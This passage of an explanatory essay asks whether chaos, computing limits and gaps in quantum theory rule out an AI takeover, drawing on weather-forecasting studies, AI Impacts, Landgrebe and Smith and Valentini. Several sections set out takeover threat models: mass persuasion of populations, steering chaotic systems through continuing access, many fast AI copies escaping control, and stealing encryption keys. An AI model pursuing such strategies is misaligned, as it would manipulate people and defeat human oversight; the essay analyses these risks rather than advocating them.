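Sun and Zhang put the limit for predicting weather systems in the middle latitudes at around two weeks, and note that operational forecasts there are generally skilful for less than ten days. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, likewise think forecasters could gain about one more week, mostly from better data about the atmosphere's starting state.

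The exact figure is not well settled. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Detailed simulations since then have given about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Researchers also dispute how much the smallest errors matter in practice. Durran and Weyn (2016) point out that in Lorenz's model, an error of a given absolute size degraded the forecast about as much whether it began at the largest scale or the smallest. Forecasters always have some error at large scales, so small-scale errors may never be their main problem.

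Vonich and Hakim's own experiment challenges the limit more directly. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on decades of weather data. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors. Ten days out, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals. In a set of 61 forecasts that they optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

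Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such states exist. Even that claim is open to doubt, because the adjustments may partly have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They accept that the adjustments probably both improved the starting states and compensated for GraphCast's mistakes.

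These models may also lack the process that sets the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that machine-learning weather models don't show the explosive growth of tiny errors that physics-based simulations do. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, error growth became more like that in the physics-based simulations, but the forecasts got worse: useful skill fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors did spread from small scales to large ones, but the models did not properly reproduce the fast early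 growth at small scales. Chen and colleagues used only one starting date, so their result is less general.

GraphCast may have kept its skill for a month only because it simulates a less chaotic atmosphere than ours. Or small errors may disturb the large patterns less than Lorenz thought, as Vonich and Hakim suspect. The second explanation has some support, because their forecasts matched the real weather of 2020 and not just another run of the model. In practice, forecasts seem to stay useful for about ten days. The limit in principle seems to be two weeks or somewhat more, with a month as a serious but unproven possibility for large-scale patterns.

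A calculated limit on prediction can be correct for one method and not apply to others. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall that Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well by learning from past weather alone, and that one estimate put the necessary record at 10<sup>30</sup> years. Today's models learn from about 40 years of data and beat the best physics-based forecasts on many common measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the record for a past day closely resembling today, which neural networks don't do.

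### Ceilings for an unlimited intellect

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson asked what chaos implies for a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, memory and computing, bound only by the laws of physics. They argue that even such a mind could do little better than humans at some tasks, though people often assume it would outperform them at nearly everything. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no mind could ever do it well, like predicting the thirtieth bounce of a pinball. Chess falls between these extremes, and computers surpassed humans at it long ago.

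The most important application is to people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of chaos in nervous systems, starting with single nerve cells. In one of the clearest experiments, the retina responds the same way to each flash of a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second. Above 9 flashes per second, the response repeats only every other flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned.

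The evidence for the whole brain is much less clear. Scalp recordings look chaotic during an epileptic seizure, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of ordinary brain activity show chaos or noise. Atomic randomness also cannot affect behaviour if activity averages out at some level between atoms and the whole brain, for example across many proteins in a cell. AI Impacts thinks it likely that chaos operates at every level for at least some important parts of the brain in some circumstances, but concedes that this is hard to show.

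A superintelligence that wanted to manipulate someone might simulate that person's brain, try thousands of sentences on the copy, and use the one that worked. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that where the brain is chaotic, the copy would stop matching the original within about a second. The growth formula gives a longer time. If errors double every 0.4 seconds, they take about 8 seconds to grow a millionfold. On either estimate, if the paper is right, the simulation would be useless for planning a conversation, let alone controlling someone's life for a year. Unpredictable people should therefore be harder to manipulate.

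This is a good argument against perfect mind control, but ordinary persuasion doesn't depend on simulating anybody. A fraudster doesn't know which recipient will answer an email, and doesn't need to. Suppose that a message persuades only one person in a hundred, and that nobody can predict which one. If it goes to a thousand people who respond independently, the chance that it persuades at least one of them is

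1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.996%

Chaos may prevent precise control of a particular person without protecting a population from someone who needs only a few helpers from it. AI Impacts partly anticipates this, noting that the statistics of behaviour may be predictable even when individual acts are not, although they might also shift chaotically.

Heninger and Johnson discuss Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson doubt the conclusion, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. They also do not claim that chaos makes AI safe,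 and they warn that it is hard to prove real systems chaotic and that one can sometimes control the chaos or engineer it away.

### Steering instead of forecasting

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong, where it also appeared. The critics accepted the calculation but denied that it limits anyone's skill at pinball. One reviewer quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. They do it by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. The essay also describes this technique, but as a way of coping with the limit on prediction. The critics think it shows that this limit need not stop players from winning.

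Feedback explains much of the difference. In the earlier example, errors double every two days. If a controller measures that system once a day and nudges it back on course, the error grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, between corrections. As long as each correction removes that growth, the controller can keep the system on course for a year without forecasting more than a day ahead. If the controller could act only on the first day, the initial error would double 182 times over the year, growing by a factor of about 10<sup>55</sup>.

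Engineers routinely control systems that are hard to predict. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is highly chaotic, but fast, fairly simple control systems can hold it in place. A pendulum will balance upside down without any measurement if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. One LessWrong commenter concludes that faster control, better prediction and more powerful intervention can substitute for each other. This weakens arguments that rely on Vallati's ceiling, which concerns only prediction. An AI system that reacted faster than people, or had more resources, could make up for poor forecasts.

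An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. A traveller who leaves for the airport three hours early doesn't need to forecast the traffic. A pinball player who cares only about the score could open the back of the machine and change the score directly. Chaos theory doesn't settle whether an AI system could find a takeover plan of this kind.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues more generally that if chaos kept AI from becoming powerful, it would also have kept humans from becoming powerful, since they faced the same limits. A critic would have to claim that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world and that only chaos is left. The weather models are a small piece of evidence against that claim, since they produced better forecasts from records that meteorologists already had.

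AI Impacts explains, however, that steering a chaotic system requires being able to act on whatever disturbs it before the errors grow too large. If atomic randomness shapes human decisions, complete control of a person would require tiny interventions inside the brain more than once a second. A controller also needs continuing access, because it loses control of a chaotic system soon after losing contact with it. People who noticed an AI system steering events could therefore try to cut it off.

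Unlike plasma, people can also change their plans when they see what an opponent is doing, or make themselves unpredictable on purpose. A guard who rolls dice to choose each night's patrol route gives a burglar no pattern to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will, on average, win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, however intelligent the opponent is.

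But randomness helps only if the opponent must commit before seeing the choice. A Japanese laboratory built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera and responding before the person can notice. Random choice is also useless when most of the options are bad. A chess player who picked moves by rolling dice would be very easy to beat, even though no opponent could predict the moves.

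So the counter-reply is strongest where people can cut off an AI system's access and have several good options, and weakest where they have given the system lasting access because they want it to do useful work. We can't work out from physics which of these situations we will be in, because that depends on how people build and use AI.

### What the limits exclude

Known physics does rule out omniscience. No AI system could forecast the weather in London on a given afternoon ten years from now, or list everything a person will say next month. Physics also makes some takeover stories absurd. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI system says something to its operator, who speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and the resulting chain of events ends with factories building the machines that kill everyone. Even if each of 30 steps had a 90% chance of going as planned, the whole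 plan would work only about 4% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup>), and no real system could be nearly that sure how a stranger would react to a tone of voice.

A plan with regular corrections can survive a failed step, because the agent can try another approach if nobody has stopped it in the meantime. Chaos therefore makes a takeover through one perfectly calculated move much less plausible than a takeover through many ordinary ones. A plan with many steps also gives people more chances to notice it.

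Unpredictability also doesn't make success improbable. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, but a bet on one has an even chance of winning. An AI system that could not know whether its attempt would work might try anyway and succeed by luck. To rule out a takeover on these grounds, one would have to show that every practical way of taking over requires a forecast that physics forbids, and that guessing would almost never succeed. Neither Vallati nor AI Impacts has shown this.

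## Limits on computing, and how much room they leave above humans

Chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee, however much it computes. Physics also limits how much it can compute, because every computer uses energy and none can send signals faster than light. If these limits were only slightly above what the human brain can do, no machine could think much faster or better than a person, and a takeover would be much harder to imagine.

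### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum energy per bit is

E = k<sub>B</sub> × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins, k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

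The MIT researcher Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about its old value must go either into another part of the memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough power for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second. The brain has very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about once a second. That works out to about 7 million erasures per signal. Nobody knows how much computing one of these signals amounts to, but the brain would be near the limit only if each signal required millions of erasures.

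Computer chips also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can do about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, or about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient. This ratio overstates the gap, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the H100 uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

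A machine can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 50 million brains use. It could power enough chips like the H100 to run about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, or a million for every synaptic signal in one brain. If one operation did the work of one signal, which is only a guess, today's hardware could already match a million brains, given the right software.

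Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so it isn't a strict limit on computing. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be recovered from the output, and in principle the operation need not give off any heat. The inputs to AND can't always be recovered, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Lloyd recounts that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation with reversible steps alone. Physics doesn't forbid a practical computer that works this way, though nobody has built one.

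### Operations per second, and the speed of light

Energy also limits speed. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed that a kilogram of matter can process at most

mc<sup>2</sup>/h ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second

where mc<sup>2</sup> is the energy equivalent of the mass and h is Planck's constant. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later put a similar limit on a sounder footing. To flip a bit, a physical system has to change into a state that one can reliably tell apart from the old one. In quantum theory, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do that, where ħ is h/2π. So the maximum rate is

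2E/πħ operations per second

For a kilogram this gives 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the machine into many processors doesn't change the total, because each has less energy and so works more slowly.

Nobody will build Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", because it would have to devote all the energy in its mass to computing, and in a real computer nearly all of that energy is locked up in its particles. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit further, and puts it at about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second for a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei. That is still 10<sup>25</sup> times as many as an H100 performs.

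Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. This limit would delay communication between the parts of a planet-sized computer. But nerve signals are far slower than light. The fastest travel at about 100 metres per second and take a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer as wide as a small country could send signals from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

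### Problems that more hardware doesn't solve

Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that faster machines hardly help. If a safe has n on-off switches and opens for only one setting, there are 2<sup>n</sup> settings to try, so each extra switch doubles the work. At one setting per operation, an H100 could try every setting of 74 switches in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, more than 10<sup>35</sup> times as fast, could manage 193. Lloyd applied the same physical limits to the whole universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), he found that the universe could have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations in its history, enough for 398 switches.

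Quantum computers could search all the possible settings of a set of switches in roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs. That would double the number of switches they could handle in the same number of steps, but the steps needed would still grow exponentially with each added switch.

This does block some things an AI system might try to do. A common form of encryption uses 256-bit keys. At 10<sup>15</sup> tries per second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10<sup>54</sup> years, and a quantum search at the same speed would still take 10<sup>16</sup> years. So if no shortcut exists, no AI system will break this encryption by brute force. An AI system might instead steal the key or talk someone into handing it over, as human criminals do.

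Many practical problems look like the safe at first. A delivery driver with 20 stops has about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible round trips, and the number grows rapidly with each further stop. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest trip in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. But drivers only need a good trip, and a method from 1976 quickly finds one at most 50% longer than the shortest, as long as no detour is shorter than the direct way. Particular cases can also be much easier than the worst case. In 2006, mathematicians found a round trip through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

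There are a few problems that no computer can solve, however fast it is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Even so, programmers can often tell whether a particular program will stop.

People face all of these limits too, and they came to dominate the Earth without quick exact solutions to exponentially hard problems.

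### Landgrebe and Smith: why machines will never rule the world

The limits discussed so far leave a great deal of room above humans, but perhaps no machine can use it. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machines can never match human intelligence, however fast they run. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. Reviewing the book, Saba (2022) called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI.

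Reduced to its main steps, it runs as follows:

1. A computer can reproduce what a system does only by running a mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, namely the human organism in its surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model that predicts such a system well enough.
4. Engineering human-level intelligence would require such a model.
5. So no machine will reach human-level intelligence, let alone surpass it.

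They use "complex system" to mean a system whose parts and their roles change over time, and whose boundary with its surroundings shifts. It draws on a steady supply of energy and never settles down, and it may be chaotic. Living bodies and stock markets are complex in this sense. A car engine is complicated but not complex, because it stays the same from day to day, so engineers can describe it with fixed equations.

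The mathematical core of the argument is that complex systems are "non-ergodic", which means that averages over many cases can't tell us what will happen to one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average result is a gain:

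(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

But a typical gambler has about as many bad rounds as good ones, and so ends up with a loss per round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, gamblers who each started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical gambler has about 50 cents. The average is so high because a handful of gamblers are extremely rich.

Training a machine learning model adjusts it until its average error on past examples is small. We can expect a small error on new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so no collection of past data is an adequate sample of it. People nevertheless respond sensibly to new situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith call this ability intelligence.

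They also reply to two common objections. One rests on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. They answer, correctly, that the theorem covers only fixed functions on a limited range of inputs and doesn't establish whether training would find the right network.

The other objection is that the brain is a physical object, and that a powerful enough quantum computer could simulate any physical object. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the claim about quantum computers is a conjecture. They add that even if it is true, simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of its roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles and everything that affects them, which nobody could measure.

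### Does a thinking machine need a perfect model?

In their reply about the brain, Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, accept that the mind is physical. They claim that we can never know its workings well enough to compute them, not that computing them would be impossible if we did. So their conclusion is about what human engineers can achieve, and no law of nature rules out a machine as intelligent as a person.

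William J. Rapaport (2023) develops this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion. They also compare their thesis to Turing's result on the halting problem, which he proved, whereas they have no proof of theirs. Rapaport finds that their evidence mostly shows that no mathematics known today can model complex systems. For the further claim that none ever will, they rely on the opinions of eminent physicists and on the size of the breakthrough it would take. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that this breakthrough would have to matter more than the invention of the calculus. That may be true, but the calculus is itself evidence that major breakthroughs in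 mathematics do happen.

Step 4 is the more serious problem. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results in any way that works. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without working the way a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith demand that a self-driving car have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have that either. To match people, a machine only has to perform within the human range, and people get by with rough and partly mistaken ideas of the world.

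Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, turns this into a dilemma. Landgrebe and Smith say that people cope with complex systems such as the weather. If coping means surviving a hurricane with the help of imperfect forecasts, then imperfect models are enough, and machines can have those. If coping requires more than imperfect models can provide, then people don't cope with hurricanes either.

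Simon adds that copying one particular thing is harder than making another of the same kind. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a typical hurricane. Similarly, the argument may show that nobody could make an exact digital copy of a particular person, but a machine with human-level intelligence would not have to resemble anybody.

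Landgrebe and Smith could reply that intelligence itself depends on the brain being complex in their sense, so that nothing simpler could have it. Simon considers this possible but unproven. He also points out that computers can run systems with many of the same features. In the Game of Life, for instance, cells on a grid follow a few simple rules and produce endlessly changing patterns.

Evolution is perhaps the best counterexample to step 4. It produced human intelligence by keeping whatever variations worked, without any model of the brain. Engineers train neural networks in a roughly similar way. They adjust millions or billions of numbers until the results improve, and nobody has to write down how the finished network should work. Landgrebe and Smith would call the network a model that will fail in new situations. But their mathematics shows only that success in new situations is not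 guaranteed, which is also true for people.

### What conversational AI does to the argument

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that a machine must be able to hold a human conversation to count as generally intelligent. They also argued that three "insurmountable" hurdles would prevent anyone from training a machine to converse convincingly, a claim that later events could test. They said that no known kind of mathematical model fits human dialogue, that dialogue varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough training data, and that much of what people mean goes unsaid and so can't be learned from what they do say. In Dormehl's interview *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022), Landgrebe recalled that customers used to ask him for chatbots and that he told them chatbots wouldn't work.

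In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

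This doesn't refute everything Landgrebe and Smith said. Even in 2019 they denied that passing Turing's original test would be a useful sign of general intelligence, and they wanted a machine that could discuss an open-ended range of subjects without people making allowances for it. Five minutes of chat is a much easier test, and a system can sound human without understanding what it says. Rapaport, who rejects their argument, also doubts that language models understand anything.

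But Landgrebe and Smith expected the hurdles to prevent convincing conversation, and machines have managed it for at least five minutes. The data were sufficient for much more than they expected. In 2026 they accept that language models capture most of syntax, and that programmers can use them very effectively if they review the output carefully. They now stress that no model captures the total behaviour of the brain, which is easier to defend but less relevant to what machines can accomplish.

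They also argue that flawed tests and leaked answers inflate AI systems' scores, though they admit that bad tests can't prove machines incapable. They predict that better tests will show machines failing on word sequences that weren't in their training. Yet almost any five-minute conversation contains sentences that nobody has written before.

Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't rule out a takeover, because a machine could take over without matching people at everything. Rapaport remarks that a machine that couldn't understand a pun might still rule the world. A thing can also do harm without a will, as the virus that Critch and Krueger describe does when it kills its host. This example counters Smith's argument, in Dormehl's interview, that a machine has no will, so it can't have an evil one, and we need fear only the people who use it.

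The argument may also be flawed. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5%, and then became 90% sure that Landgrebe and Smith had ruled one out, would still be left with a chance of about 0.5%.

### Why humans are probably not the maximum

As Critch and Krueger say, evolution probably didn't make humans unsurpassable. It worked under several restrictions that an engineer doesn't face. Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, and a bigger brain helps with that only if its benefits outweigh the extra food it needs. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. And evolution works by modifying what already exists, so it couldn't replace slow nerve fibres with wires.

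Humans are also the first species on Earth to do science. If much less intelligent animals could have done it, one of them would probably have started earlier. This suggests that humans are close to the minimum intelligence that science requires, which gives no reason to think they are close to the maximum that physics allows.

We have to check the argument separately for each ability, because evolution sometimes comes close to a physical optimum. Some cells in the human eye respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so no camera could be much more sensitive in that respect. For raw computing, the figures for energy and signal speed suggest that the brain is very far from the limit, but we can't infer from them how much extra intelligence the extra computing would produce. On problems like the safe with switches, a trillion times more computing is enough to handle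 only 40 more switches. In chess, by contrast, faster hardware and better programs took computers well past the best human players.

### Many fast copies

A machine could be very powerful without being cleverer than a person, because it could be copied quickly. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than 20 years, while copying a program takes minutes or hours. Critch and Krueger expect that once someone develops a useful AI capability, others will replicate it many times.

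Imagine a program that does research as well as a good human scientist. Suppose that its owners run 100,000 copies, that each works ten times as fast as a person, and that they work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. In a year they would do

100,000 × 10 × 168/40 = 4.2 million

person-years of work, which is more than the entire workforce of New Zealand does in a year. Human organisations already show what numbers can achieve: no individual could design and build an airliner, but companies do it routinely. Critch and Krueger name "technological autonomy", the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers, as one of the capabilities that could let AI escape human control. A large enough group of fast copies might have it even if no single copy was a genius. Turing imagined something similar in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would not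 die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits".

These copies would not be omniscient. They could not forecast next month's weather, and they might all make the same mistakes, since they would share the same training. They would also have to wait for the world. If a fraction f of a project can't be hurried, because crops have to grow or a factory has to be built, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

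1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

With f = 10% and s = 10, the project goes about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times as fast. The copies would also need chips and electricity, which people control at first and could withhold if they noticed a problem in time.

Known physics limits AI, but the limits are so far above the human level that they can't rule out a takeover. Undiscovered physics might raise them further, though an AI system could outgrow human control long before reaching the known limits.

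## If quantum theory is incomplete

Vallati's idea that an advanced AI system might uncover hidden variables assumes that the universe is "deterministic, and therefore fully predictable", as he put it in The Conversation. But a deterministic universe is not necessarily predictable. Hidden variables would remove chance from physics, but chaos would still make even a game of pinball unpredictable.

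Still, a machine that could read hidden variables could do things that known physics forbids, and a machine that used some other gap in quantum theory might too. How much this adds to the risk of a takeover depends on which gaps are still open and how likely anyone is to build something that uses them.

### What Bell's theorem excludes

Einstein hoped that each particle carries hidden variables, so that nothing done far away could affect it instantly. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no theory of this kind can match the predictions of quantum theory.

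A simple version of his argument uses pairs of entangled photons. The two photons of a pair fly apart, and each meets a polarising filter set at random to 0, 60 or 120 degrees. Quantum theory makes two predictions:

- If the filters have the same angle, the photons always do the same thing: both pass or both stop.
- If the angles differ, the photons do the same thing only a quarter of the time.

Suppose each photon carries hidden instructions for all three angles. To satisfy the first prediction, both photons must carry the same instructions, for example "pass, pass, stop". There are three angles but only two possible answers, so at least two angles must have the same answer. At least one of the three pairs of different angles therefore gives agreement, so the photons should agree at least a third of the time. Quantum theory predicts agreement only a quarter of the time, and experiments have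 supported it, so the instructions can't exist.

Bell's theorem allows hidden variables if they are "nonlocal", meaning that a measurement in one place instantly affects particles somewhere else. *Signal-Locality in Hidden-Variables Theories* notes that proofs like Bell's also assume that the hidden variables and the choice of measurement settings have no common cause, and that the future doesn't influence the past. Few physicists want to give up either assumption.

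### Hidden variables that stay hidden

A nonlocal theory already exists. Louis de Broglie proposed it in 1927 and David Bohm developed it in 1952. In their theory every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The particle's velocity is

velocity = j/|ψ|<sup>2</sup>

where ψ is the wavefunction, |ψ|<sup>2</sup> gives the probability of finding the particle at each point in ordinary quantum theory, and j describes how that probability flows. Nothing in this is random. Given the wave and the starting positions, the equation fixes everything that happens afterwards.

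But nobody knows the starting positions. In its standard form, the theory assumes that they are distributed according to |ψ|<sup>2</sup>, and the equation of motion preserves this distribution. The theory therefore makes exactly the same predictions as quantum theory, including the uncertainty. Measuring more carefully doesn't help, because the measuring instrument consists of particles with the same uncertainty. A measurement gentle enough to barely disturb the wave gives a reading too blurred to be useful.

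In *Subquantum Information and Computation*, Valentini (2002) compares this to a universe where everything is at the same temperature. Such a universe contains plenty of energy, but no engine, however well designed, can extract work from it. He argues in *Hidden Variables, Statistical Mechanics and the Early Universe* that our universe has suffered a "subquantum heat death" of this kind.

This counts against Vallati's suggestion. Humans have had a theory of hidden variables for about a century, and it hasn't helped them predict when an atom will decay. If the standard version is true, a superintelligence would be no better off, because knowing that the positions exist would not give it access to them.

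### Matter that would reveal them

Valentini thinks the |ψ|<sup>2</sup> rule may describe a state the universe settled into soon after the Big Bang, and that some particles from that time may not follow it. He describes how to recognise them using hydrogen atoms at their lowest energy. In an ordinary cloud of these atoms, the average distance between electron and nucleus is 1.5 times the Bohr radius, a known length. If a random sample from a cloud in space gave a clearly different average, the rest of that cloud would probably break the rule too.

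Such matter would make a very good measuring instrument. Suppose that we want the position x of an ordinary particle, and use an unusual particle as a pointer. A brief interaction of strength a and duration t moves the pointer from y<sub>0</sub> to

y = y<sub>0</sub> + a × t × x

If we know y<sub>0</sub> to within a width w, we can find x to within w/(at) by reading y. To leave the ordinary particle's wave undisturbed, the product at has to be small, say a thousandth, so we need to know the pointer's starting position a thousand times more precisely than we want to know x. That isn't possible with ordinary matter, but it might be with matter that broke the |ψ|<sup>2</sup> rule.

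One could follow a particle's hidden path by repeating the measurement. One could also eavesdrop on quantum encryption undetected, and read all the results of a quantum computation that normally yields only one. In *Signal-Locality and Subquantum Information in Deterministic Hidden-Variables Theories*, Valentini proves that this sort of matter would also allow instantaneous signals in every deterministic hidden-variables theory that agrees with quantum theory in the ordinary case.

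Every system physicists have tested obeys the |ψ|<sup>2</sup> rule, as Valentini accepts. To use hidden variables, an AI system would therefore have to find some very unusual matter, which may not exist. Even then it would have difficulty forecasting the weather, because it would have to read an enormous number of particles and any remaining errors would still grow. Using hidden variables for computing is more worrying.

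### Three reasons to look beyond quantum theory

Hidden variables are only one way quantum theory could be incomplete. Kent, whose criticism of the collider safety reports came up earlier, considers several others in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, first published in a Royal Society journal in 2025. Kent has three separate reasons for expecting new physics.

The first is the measurement problem. Quantum theory gives the probabilities of measurement results without defining what counts as a measurement. The many-worlds interpretation is meant to avoid this problem. In it, every possible result occurs in some world. Kent objects that no series of results could then count against the theory, because someone in some world was bound to see it. He concedes that many-worlds ideas now seem to dominate in some fields, such as cosmology. He also faults the alternatives,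 because de Broglie and Bohm's theory has no satisfactory version that fits relativity, and experiments have ruled out much of the range in which the best-known "collapse" theories could be true.

The second reason is that nobody has a satisfactory quantum theory of gravity, or any evidence that gravity follows quantum rules. If it doesn't, it might allow what Kent calls "post-quantum" measurements, which reveal more about a quantum system than quantum theory permits.

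His third reason is consciousness. If consciousness had no effect on the physical world, evolution could not have selected for it, and it would be odd that our experiences suit our survival so well. Kent follows William James in taking this fit as a sign that consciousness does have effects, which would require new laws. But he admits that he can't yet give a satisfactory model of these effects, and that known physics describes living creatures very well without one. Many philosophers and scientists would reject the whole argument.

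### How new physics could make hard searches easy

Quantum theory is linear, meaning that each part of a superposition evolves as if the others were not there. In *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that if this were even slightly false, quantum computers could solve those problems in polynomial time.

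Recall the safe with n switches, which opens for only one of 2<sup>n</sup> settings. An ordinary quantum computer can process all the settings in superposition, but measuring it reveals only one. Abrams and Lloyd's method concentrates the answer in a single quantum bit:

1. If no setting opens the safe, the bit ends up in the state 0.
2. If exactly one setting does, the bit ends up in a slightly different state, at an angle of about 1/2<sup>n</sup> radians from 0.
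3. Linear operations can rotate these two states but never change the angle between them, so for large n no practical measurement can tell them apart.
4. A nonlinear operation can stretch the angle. If each use doubles it, n uses bring it to about one radian, which is easy to detect.

This shows whether a solution exists. To find it, one checks whether there is a solution with the first switch up, sets that switch accordingly, and does the same for each remaining switch. A 256-bit encryption key is far beyond the reach of brute-force search, but finding it this way takes at most 256 × 256 (about 65,000) doublings, plus some repeats.

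The same method would work for all NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a fast method for one gives a fast method for all. (The conjecture P ≠ NP could still be true, because it concerns ordinary computers.) But as Scott Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, an ordinary computer with a moderate amount of memory could imitate any nonlinear quantum computer, given enough time, so Turing's halting problem would remain unsolvable.

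The stretching must be extremely precise, because it magnifies small errors along with the answer. For the 256-bit key, an error of one part in 2<sup>256</sup> would spoil the result. Abrams and Lloyd give a second method that appears to tolerate small errors in at least one nonlinear theory, proposed by the physicist Steven Weinberg. But they think quantum theory is in all likelihood exactly linear, and experiments have confirmed its linearity to high accuracy.

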